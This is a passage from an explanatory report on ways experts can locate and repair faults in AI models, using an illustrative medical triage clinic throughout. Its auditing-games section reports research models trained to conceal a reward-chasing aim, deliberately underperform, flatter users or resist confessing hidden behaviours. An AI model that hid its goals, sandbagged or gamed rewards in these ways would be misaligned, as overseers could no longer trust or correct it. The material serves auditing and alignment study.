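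| After further training | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

Without any new labels, the repaired classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on the balanced labels. Its predictions' agreement with gender fell almost to the 50% expected by chance. Human judgement also gave higher accuracy on the worst group than an automatic choice of features. When Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose the 55 features most responsible for gender, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%. The researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons, and ablating 55 neurons chosen with the balanced labels gave a profession accuracy of only 75.5%.

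This is good evidence that experts can correct a fault that isn't visible in their training labels. It doesn't support the idea that one judgement is enough, because the classifier's reliance on gender was spread over 55 of the 67 features inspected. In the clinic's table, one internal part in twenty was at fault and each repair had a large effect, whereas this repair depended on removing the faulty features together. At the table's rate of half an hour per part, inspecting all 67 features would take 33.5 hours, and the clinic has only 20 left after set-up.

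The conditions were also favourable, because the model was tiny and the researchers who judged the features knew what kind of fault they had planted. Gender is usually easy to recognise in text, whereas a physician might struggle to tell a feature for age from one for frailty. The autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and an expert can't inspect a fault in that remainder.

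### The repeat on a larger model

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, Claude read five texts that activated it and the five words it promoted most, then scored how closely the feature related to gender and to each profession. Claude often missed connections that people saw, and its agreement with human judgements, measured by Cohen's kappa, was .44 for gender and .58 for profession. The policy experts at Google Ads agreed with one another more closely, at about .8.

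The researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, which has more than two billion parameters. They also added a pair of professions, architects and journalists. These are the best results from any of the autoencoders they tried:

| | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professors and nurses | 72% → 91% | 77% → 52% |
| Pythia-70M, architects and journalists | 63% → 88% | 86% → 53% |
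| Gemma-2-2B, professors and nurses | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architects and journalists | 80% → 55% | 69% → 94% |

The classifier built on Gemma already relied mainly on profession, although its training data was just as ambiguous. Removing gender features could therefore have changed little, so Karvonen and colleagues instead removed the profession features and made the classifier rely on gender. The result shows that they could separate the two concepts in a larger model, but not that they could repair a real fault there. The classifier's preference also varied with settings such as how many examples it processed at a time.

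Better autoencoders can reduce the set-up work. Marks and colleagues needed 16 autoencoders at different points in Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues used a newer design and reached 90% accuracy in predicting profession with only one.

They also turned the experiment into a benchmark, whose score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with ideal labels − original accuracy)

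The original SHIFT result, before further training, is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a version of the benchmark on Gemma-2-2B with a public autoencoder. The score was 0.17 with 10 features ablated and 0.35 with 500. The benchmark chooses the features automatically and covers other tasks, so the comparison with 0.86 is rough. Chanin advises against using it to judge autoencoders, because scores sometimes fell as an autoencoder was trained for longer. But if a repair needed 500 features, a physician reviewing two features an hour would need 250 hours.

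### Earlier tests with outside judges

In two older studies, people outside the research team judged features. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) used small text classifiers with 30 features each. Crowd workers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated a feature and said which category the phrases suggested. If most workers disagreed with the way the classifier used the feature, the researchers disabled that feature and retrained the final layer. Ten people judged each feature, so each classifier required 300 judgements.

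Disabling about 11 features in a classifier that separated surgeons' biographies from nurses' reduced one measure of gender bias from 0.338 to 0.149 and another from 0.250 to 0.163. Disabling features also helped a classifier that told Christian texts from atheist ones partly by their writers' names. With about 14 features disabled, its score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar texts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere.

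The workers' judgements made gender bias worse in a classifier for abusive language. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept them because they looked relevant. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender words, 18 of the 30. This reduced most of the bias but lowered the classifier's score by up to 4%. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, so that an expert can remove the gender part and keep the abuse part.

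Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also point out that the work grows with the number of features, and BERT-base, a common language model of the time, has 768 in the layer they would inspect. FIND is the only one of the 15 studies in the survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* in which people gave feedback on features. The survey found that FIND worked better on conspicuous faults, such as gender bias, than on subtle ones, such as patterns a classifier had learned from clothing reviews.

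In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) reduced the number of features that people would have to read. The final layer of their image classifier used 2,048 features for each category. They trained a replacement that used 20 to 30, which lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. They showed people five of the features for an unnamed category and asked which of three pictures the model would match to it most strongly. People were right 63% of the time with the replacement layer and 36% with the original, compared with 33% for guessing.

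For more than 30% of the replacement layer's mistakes, setting one feature to zero was enough to correct the prediction. This supports the idea that a single feature can cause an error, but the figure treats each picture separately and doesn't count the correct predictions that a permanent change would spoil.

The same method exposed a side effect of an earlier repair. Other researchers had trained a classifier of toxic comments to stop treating words for religious and other identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues found that the repaired classifier treated those words as signs that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of a toxic comment made the version with few features classify it as non-toxic 74% of the time. The ordinary version made the same mistake 62% of the time, although the problem was much less visible in its final layer.

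### Steering a model

Ablation switches a feature off, while *steering* turns a direction in the activity up or down:

steered activity = x + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction *v* represents, and a negative α weakens it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes how the company had earlier made its model Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up a feature for the bridge.

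Software can also find a direction without a sparse autoencoder. A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Lambert explains that software can build one from a written description of the trait, by taking the model's average activity when the trait is present and subtracting the average when it's absent. Writing the description might take an expert minutes, while reading dozens of features might take hours. A clinic could build an age vector in a similar way, from pairs of intake notes that differ only in the patient's age.

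Engineers can subtract the unwanted trait's vector whenever the model answers. In *preventive steering*, they instead add it during fine-tuning. Suppose the training answers contain flattery at level 5 and the model starts at level 1. Ordinary training changes the parameters to raise flattery by 4 levels. If steering already supplies that increase, training doesn't need to change the parameters to produce it. When engineers stop steering after training, the model goes back to level 1.

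Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two methods while training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on 1,000 facts from after its original training. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to make up facts, so they steered strongly enough to bring fabrication back to its original level.

| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
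| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering at each answer | 37% |
| Preventive steering during fine-tuning | 79% |

With preventive steering, the model learned 14 points less than it otherwise would have, compared with 56 points less with steering at each answer. Steering at each answer also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but preventive steering did not. When Chen and Arditi used preventive steering with harmless medical data, flattery and fabrication fell to about zero and the MMLU score hardly changed.

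A knowledge test can miss other side effects, though. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried the method on three models and measured how often they refused harmful requests. In one test, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 61% to 91% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 4% to 22% of the time with the strongest preventive steering against invention. The models' tendency to invent things, the target of the steering, stayed at 70% or above. Tang and colleagues think much of the safety gain may have come from undoing damage done by the fine-tuning data.

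Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. In the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one safety test, while a second test showed a slight improvement and a third showed no change. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points in any of these experiments, so they did not reveal the safety problems. Each result comes from a single training run, but the large shifts appeared in all three models.

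Tang and colleagues reduced the target traits less than Chen and Arditi did, possibly because they steered one layer of each model instead of every layer. They also used training data that provoked the traits more strongly. A clinic that steered its model against age would need to test much more than the recommendations for older patients, and that testing could use up many of the hours it saved by not reading features.

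### Blocking only what fine-tuning adds

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that ablating a concept also removes its legitimate uses. Age is a clear example, given the added risk that Nguyen found in the oldest patients. Their method, GRASP, leaves the model's existing use of a concept alone and tries to stop fine-tuning from adding to it:

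1. Engineers fine-tune the model normally and record how its parameters changed.
2. In each part that they fine-tuned, they find the one direction that accounts for most of the change.
3. They discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. This time they remove from every update the portion that lies along that direction.

If *g* is the update that training calls for and *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected update is:

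g − (g · d)d

The method assumes that an unwanted influence pushes the model the same way in every example, while a complicated task pushes it in many ways, so the common push should dominate the overall change. If that assumption is wrong, the direction may represent something useful, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the field inspect it before engineers block it. For the clinic, inspecting directions could mean making a handful of judgements instead of dozens.

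One test of GRASP used a model with 32 billion parameters that had begun to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. GRASP removed all of the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. On a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it cut harmful answers to about a fifth.

These results don't necessarily contradict Goodfire's warning that models learn to work around a deleted direction during training. Goodfire was describing a direction fixed in advance, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, while GRASP takes its direction from the changes that fine-tuning made. Goodfire also expects the deletion to fail eventually, and GRASP might also fail in a longer training run.

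### Goodfire's first results

Goodfire's first experiment uses a model's internal activity to reward the model instead of editing its updates. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, to make fewer false claims. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled claims in the model's answers as supported or false. The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning trained the model to earn higher scores.

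The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the retrained model making fewer mistakes before any correction. Another 13 came from corrections that fixed a false claim, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no retraining, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims than it did alone, so more than half of the benefit was available without changing the model.

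The probes cost about one-ninetieth as much per correction as Gemini, so they could use a fixed set of labels to give feedback on a very large number of new answers. That would be valuable if physicians supplied the labels, but they would still have to judge individual claims, as they do in output feedback. The experiment doesn't test Goodfire's larger idea, that one comment about a feature could replace many such judgements.

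## Does careful selection beat random choice?

Active learning and influence functions are worth setting up only if the items they choose expose more faults, or teach the model more, than the same number of items drawn at random. Otherwise, the clinic should give its physician a random set of cases. In several experiments that compared chosen items with a random baseline, random choice often did just as well.

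### Random and chosen preference pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared careful selection with random choice of preference pairs, using four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. At each step, the model being trained wrote several answers to each prompt, an AI judge picked the better answer in some of the possible pairs, and the model trained directly on those choices. Both methods used the same number of labels, so they differed only in which pairs the judge saw.

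The acquisition rule worked in two stages. It first picked the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from how improbable the model's own *M* answers were:

entropy ≈ −(1/M) × Σ log p(answer)

From those prompts, it selected the pairs of answers with the largest gap in score. An answer's score was how far training had raised the model's own probability of giving that answer above its starting level.

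Oh and colleagues trained the models to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. The *win rate* is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the version it started from. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and active learning in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. These five combinations show the range:

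| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability change, random | Capability change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.56 | −0.58 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
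| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained on chosen pairs did no better than the version it started from.

Active learning also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle instead of 9. Three minutes of computing would still be worthwhile for a clinic that pays a physician for five minutes per judgement, if it saved even one judgement. The more serious problem is that the chosen pairs brought no consistent benefit.

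Oh and colleagues think that modern models learn so much in pretraining that preference training mostly adjusts their style. If so, nearly any pair of the model's own answers is useful for training, and random pairs are already varied. The DeepMind experiment by Asghari and colleagues supports this explanation, because labeling the model's newest answers reduced the number of labels needed even when the pairs were random.

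The main limit of the study is that Oh and colleagues tested only one acquisition rule, and it wasn't based on diversity. That rule's failure is weak evidence that others will fail, because DeltaUCB did much better than random choice in tests by Melikidze and colleagues. Oh and colleagues also leave open whether their result holds for much larger models or for tasks such as writing code.

### Protection against collapse

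The capability changes in the table are average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard benchmarks. They show the clearest benefit of active learning in the study. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from Beaver, a reward model built for safety, it lost 9.55 points with random pairs and none with pairs chosen by active learning. With DeBERTa in place of Beaver, it lost 12.35 points with random pairs and 0.39 with chosen ones. Results with random pairs varied widely because only some runs collapsed.

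An automatic judge can give a collapsed model a high score. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, answers initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The win rate had still risen above 70%, presumably because an empty answer contains nothing harmful. A physician would notice an empty recommendation immediately, but if engineers train a reward model on the physician's judgements and let it score the other answers, a similar collapse could go unnoticed between the physician's checks.

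Active learning didn't always prevent collapse. In instruction-following training with Skywork, a strong reward model, as the judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost about 9.5 points whether pairs were selected by active learning or at random. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only when active learning selected the pairs. Each average covers three runs, so a single collapse can change it a lot. A clinic worried about collapse would do better to test the model after every round than to rely on the acquisition rule.

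### Removing influential training examples

Influence rankings have also performed poorly against random choice. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove certain behaviours from OLMo-3 7B, an open language model. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during fine-tuning. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

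For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee ranked the examples with influence functions, with two methods based on the model's internal activity, and with a language model that read every example. They then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% and retrained the model. Except for refusal, the behaviours generally declined no more than when they removed the same number of examples at random. Although only about 0.2% of the examples contained some version of "your feelings are valid", removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less often.

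Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had most of these habits. The last part of its pretraining included conversations with an assistant, and fine-tuning may only have made it act like an assistant more consistently. When they fine-tuned it only on coding problems, most of the habits still appeared. The exception was refusal, which was also the only behaviour they could filter out, and this suggests that it came from particular examples.

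Earlier studies had raised doubts about influence functions in language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which deleting influential examples or giving them more weight often had little advantage over doing the same to random ones. It also cites Bae and colleagues (2022), who found that influence estimates can match the effects of such changes poorly. Other studies tested whether influence functions find the text that a model learned a fact from. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) and Chang and colleagues (2025) got better results with a keyword search. Ruis and colleagues (2025) found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

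If deleting the selected examples doesn't fix the model, the ranking may have picked the wrong examples, or it may have picked the right ones but deleting them was a poor repair. These explanations call for different responses, and two recent papers help to distinguish them.

### Whether the rankings find the right examples

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the rankings on text whose role they could check:

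1. They chose something a model could learn, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and removed every sentence they could identify that taught it.
2. They trained one model on the full text and another on what remained, and kept the test questions that only the full model got right.
3. They ranked training sentences by their influence on those questions and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

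Each question had a right and a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked each sentence by how much more it supported the right version:

contrast = influence on the right version − influence on the wrong version

These are the best results from three ways of calculating influence, for the models trained on the most text:

| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten from the removed set |
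|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection of public text | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

The rankings for facts did far better than chance, although the results look poor. Sentences about the facts were very rare. Sindlinger and colleagues removed only 0.6% of the general collection and 1.2% of Wikipedia for all the facts combined, so ten random sentences would almost never have included one about a particular fact. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were also related to the fact. For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

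A keyword search did better than influence functions on "himself" and "herself", where all ten of its top sentences came from the removed set. If an expert can describe a fault in searchable terms, engineers may not need influence functions. Once the triage physician suspects one hospital's policy for patients over 75, a database query will find the records. An influence ranking is more useful before anyone suspects the policy.

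Sindlinger and colleagues used small models with an old design and trained each one only once, so the percentages could differ for a modern system. But their results suggest why deleting training data often has so little effect. The model trained on the full Wikipedia text got 659 of the tested facts right. A new model trained without the removed sentences still got 398 of those right. The filter probably missed some relevant text, and related facts can also be enough for a model to produce the right answer. If removing every sentence researchers could find leaves 60% of the facts in place, removing only the few most influential ones may well do nothing.

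### Rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues used the same ranking approach with a different repair. They wanted four language models to decline more often when asked questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used influence functions to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their effect on this behaviour, then took the 1,600 (2.5%) expected to encourage it most and the 1,600 expected to discourage it most. In one of the discouraging examples, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the recorded answer compared them anyway.

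They then retrained each model from the same starting point after making one of four changes to the selected examples:

- deleting them;
- doubling their weight;
- replacing their answers with a polite refusal to answer;
- replacing their answers with an agreement to help.

Deletion and extra weight are forms of reweighting, and their effects were weak and inconsistent. They didn't reliably beat the same change to random examples, and sometimes they moved the behaviour the wrong way. Using more examples or different weights didn't help. Rewriting the answers as refusals had much larger effects. The table shows how many of the unanswerable questions each model declined to answer:

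| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the selected examples beat rewriting random ones in every row, and the effect grew with the number of examples. Replacing the answers with agreement moved the models in the opposite direction. In a comparison on the smallest model, influence functions also chose better examples to rewrite than gradient similarity or the example's loss did. The ranking therefore identified useful examples to change, even though deleting examples gave little evidence of this.

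This is probably because deleting an example leaves many others that train the same behavior, while rewriting it trains a new one. Luo and colleagues found that the selected examples often involved unanswerable questions, including some that should have been answered with a refusal but weren't. When they recalculated influence with the new answers, the examples that had discouraged refusal now encouraged it. They also tried choosing examples by how strongly the model's internal activity indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting those as refusals had little effect, probably because many already were refusals.

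Rewriting doesn't always work, however. Rosser and Lee removed the bold type from their training data, and the model used bold just as often afterwards. If the model had learned to use bold before fine-tuning, cleaner examples may not have been enough to stop it.

The models in Luo and colleagues' experiment also declined more questions that they should have answered, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. OLMo2-7B, for instance, declined many more unanswerable questions, but its accuracy stayed at about 70%. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues used the same method to make OLMo2-7B refuse harmful requests. On one test, its score for refusing them rose from 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.80 after random rewriting. But its score on a test of unnecessary refusals, where higher is better, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

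The new answers came from a list of stock sentences, and no expert wrote them. A physician who spent fifteen minutes on each of 1,600 triage cases would need 400 hours, ten times the clinic's budget. Rewriting is practical when an expert can give a rule that engineers can apply to many examples, such as the correct level of urgency for a simple sprain. It is much harder when every case needs its own answer.

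### When selection pays

Suppose 1% of the items in a large collection are faulty. An expert who checks 500 at random should find about 5 faults. If a selection method is right 20% of the time, the same 500 checks should find about 100. But the method's advantage depends on how common the faults are:

| Share of items that are faulty | Faults found in 500 random checks | Found if 20% of chosen items are faulty | Found by perfect selection | Largest possible advantage |
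|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 100 | 500 | 100 times |
| 5% | 25 | 100 | 500 | 20 times |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 500 | 5 times |
| 50% | 250 | 100 | 500 | 2 times |

If a selection method picks a faulty item 20% of the time, the expert finds 20 times as many faults as with random choice when 1% of all items are faulty. The expert finds the same number when 20% are faulty, and fewer when half are. Even perfect selection can only double the number found in that last case, shown in the table's last row. The same arithmetic applies to active learning, which looks for informative items instead of faulty ones. If half the items would teach the model something useful, careful selection gains little.

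Selection also has to repay its set-up time. With *H* hours in total and *s* hours of set-up, it finds more faults than random checking when

share of chosen items that are faulty / share of all items that are faulty > H / (H − s)

In the clinic's table, setting up the search of the training data takes 4 of the 40 hours, so the chosen cases need a fault rate only 11% higher than that of random cases to match random checking. With 20 hours of set-up, the rate would need to be twice as high, so if half of all cases were faulty, even perfect selection would only match random checking.

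This calculation counts the faults that an expert finds, but a repair can depend more on those that remain. Rosser and Lee show this in a test with 12,000 training examples, half of them risky financial advice that made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed 6,000 examples with each method:

| How they chose what to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
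|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

The best method stopped the harmful answers because it left only 163 bad examples, compared with nearly 3,000 after random choice. It did so by removing less than twice as many bad examples as random choice did. No physician could read 12,000 cases, so a repair like this needs software that can recognise the fault and act on every item. The language model did this much better than influence functions, but only after the researchers described what to look for.

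### Reconciling the results

The share of useful items may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. This is an inference, because the studies also differ in models, methods and measures, and none varied the share of useful items while keeping everything else the same.

Selection usually did well where useful items were rare. Clickbait was rare in the Google Ads study, and the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues sought were rarer still. Wrong labels were more common in the preference data that Min and colleagues checked, where 13% of labels were wrong. Perfect selection could therefore have found nearly eight times as many wrong labels as random choice, and influence functions found 3.6 times as many.

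Oh and colleagues, by contrast, drew all their pairs from one model's current answers, and most of those pairs were probably useful. Melikidze and colleagues drew each prompt's answers from 30 different models. The quality of those answers probably varied more, so the choice of acquisition rule could help or hurt more. Rosser and Lee's results fit this explanation too. Of the habits they studied, only refusal seemed to come from a small set of examples, and it was the only one they could filter out.

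Guo and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way. If most prompts in an ordinary preference dataset are useful, dropping 90% of them shouldn't have produced a better model. Perhaps the model learned very little from many of those prompts, but that needs a separate test.

Whether careful selection beats random choice also depends on what the labels are for. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) simulated a laboratory that can measure 96 versions of a protein at a time and wants to predict which versions work best. They replayed 36 existing datasets, starting with 96 measurements and adding 96 in each of six rounds, while a language model adjusted the predictor's settings. When they used a rule that favoured versions that might be among the best, instead of measuring random ones, the predictor's score for finding the top tenth in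 the test data rose from 0.36 to 0.41. But its ranking of all the versions got worse, with the correlation falling from about 0.57 to 0.52. The clinic could face the same trade-off if it fills its training data with suspected errors and neglects ordinary patients.

In the clinic's illustrative figures, 5% of recommendations are wrong because of age, so perfect selection could find up to 20 times as many of these errors as random checking. Uncertainty sampling would probably find fewer than random checking, because the model is confident when it makes them. The physician could spend the first ten hours checking 120 random recommendations and expect to find about six of the errors. Those should be enough to suggest that age is involved. The engineers could then search for similar cases for the physician to judge in the remaining 30 hours.

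## Does looking inside help an expert find and fix the fault?

The case for correcting internal components depends on three claims: experts notice faults sooner when they can see inside a model, engineers can locate the component responsible, and changing that component is the best repair. SHIFT, the experiment that removed gender from a profession classifier, supports the last two claims, but its researchers already knew which fault they were looking for.

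### Faults that nobody suspects

A *spurious feature* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that detects arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. The paper examines whether someone who had never thought about the tag would discover the problem from an explanation of the model.

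They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw a map of the pixels that affected a prediction, a score for the model's reliance on each of several named concepts, or the training images that influence functions ranked highest. One group knew that the model might rely on a spurious feature, and the other didn't. These are the median ratings for a model that did rely on one:

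| Explanation | People without a warning | People with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Map of pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw the explanations hesitated but did not reject the model. Only those who were warned and saw the concept scores leaned towards rejecting it, and concept scores work only if someone has already included the spurious feature in the list of concepts. Seeing the influential training images also lowered the unwarned group's rating of a sound model from 4 to 3, so the images raised doubt without helping people tell a faulty model from a sound one. This result is as much evidence against training-data feedback as against looking inside the model.

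*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper that proposes another way to test explanations on unknown faults, gives a more hopeful view of some of them. In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a surprise discovery in a dataset they were building of harmful and harmless requests. Using sparse autoencoder features, they quickly found that the two kinds differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. They think they could have found this without the autoencoder, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when looking for spurious correlations and poor data.

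For the clinic, this is another reason to start with random recommendations and to use internal tools mainly to confirm a suspicion about age.

### Auditing games

Researchers measure the value of internal tools more directly with *auditing games*. They train a model to have a hidden fault and ask an investigator to find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains how they score each tool:

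uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate of the same investigator without it

In the best-known game, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to chase high scores at the expense of its real task and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the aim. People can therefore uncover a fault that a model hides, but this result doesn't show how much internal access helped them. *AuditBench* also cites a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, in which questioning models without seeing inside them (*black-box* access) wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

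People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

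| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model has to start its answer with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI model to write many different prompts for the investigator. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Steering hurt the investigation because the steered models often generated false confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

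Other internal tools helped with some models and reduced success with others. Among models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. In one of the best cases for sparse autoencoders, the investigator detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1 of 16 with chat alone. But forcing the model to start its reply with chosen words, with the second AI's help, succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

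The investigator also failed to use some helpful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. A physician could similarly see a feature for age near the top of a list and not realise that it was causing the errors.

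### When a model's own explanation is wrong

Questioning a model without looking inside it works well if the model explains itself truthfully, so internal tools should help most when it doesn't. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small language models. Each made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. A hidden rule determined the decision from one to four of those facts. Some models were trained to state the true rule, some to state a false one, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

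An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with additional information, and predicted 90 more. The table shows how many it got right:

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
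| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

*Relevance patching* estimates how much each fact pushed the decision towards yes or no. It refines a simpler method that uses the gradient:

importance of a fact = size of the slope of (score for yes − score for no) as the fact's input changes

Relevance patching worked best whenever the model's explanation was missing or false. Its lead over showing the decisions alone grew from about 4 points to 10 when the investigator saw only three decisions. The internal information partly replaced further examples, which is encouraging for an expert with little time.

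Zhong and colleagues found that the autoencoder features were no better than chance at distinguishing facts that affected the decision from facts that didn't, which is why the features added nothing. The readings from another tool, the logit lens, which translates activity from the middle of a network into likely next words, depended far more on which fact it was reading than on whether that fact affected the decision. The clinic's model could likewise have a feature that responds to every elderly patient but barely affects their place in the queue. The engineers should therefore show the physician how much each feature changes the recommendation, as well as which notes activate it.

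A test using medically biased models gave mixed results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter model to choose a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator began with ten biased answers and had 15 turns to identify the bias. Using an internal tool took two of those turns, so the test accounted for some of the resources the tool requires.

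The investigator did best on race and worst on age. Its reports on race improved with each of the three internal tools: honesty steering, sparse autoencoder features and a display of the words that the model's internal activity favoured. Honesty steering lowered its average score on age by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Investigators without internal tools did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). Asking the model for its reasoning is therefore a sensible first step, although it will miss a bias that the model never mentions.

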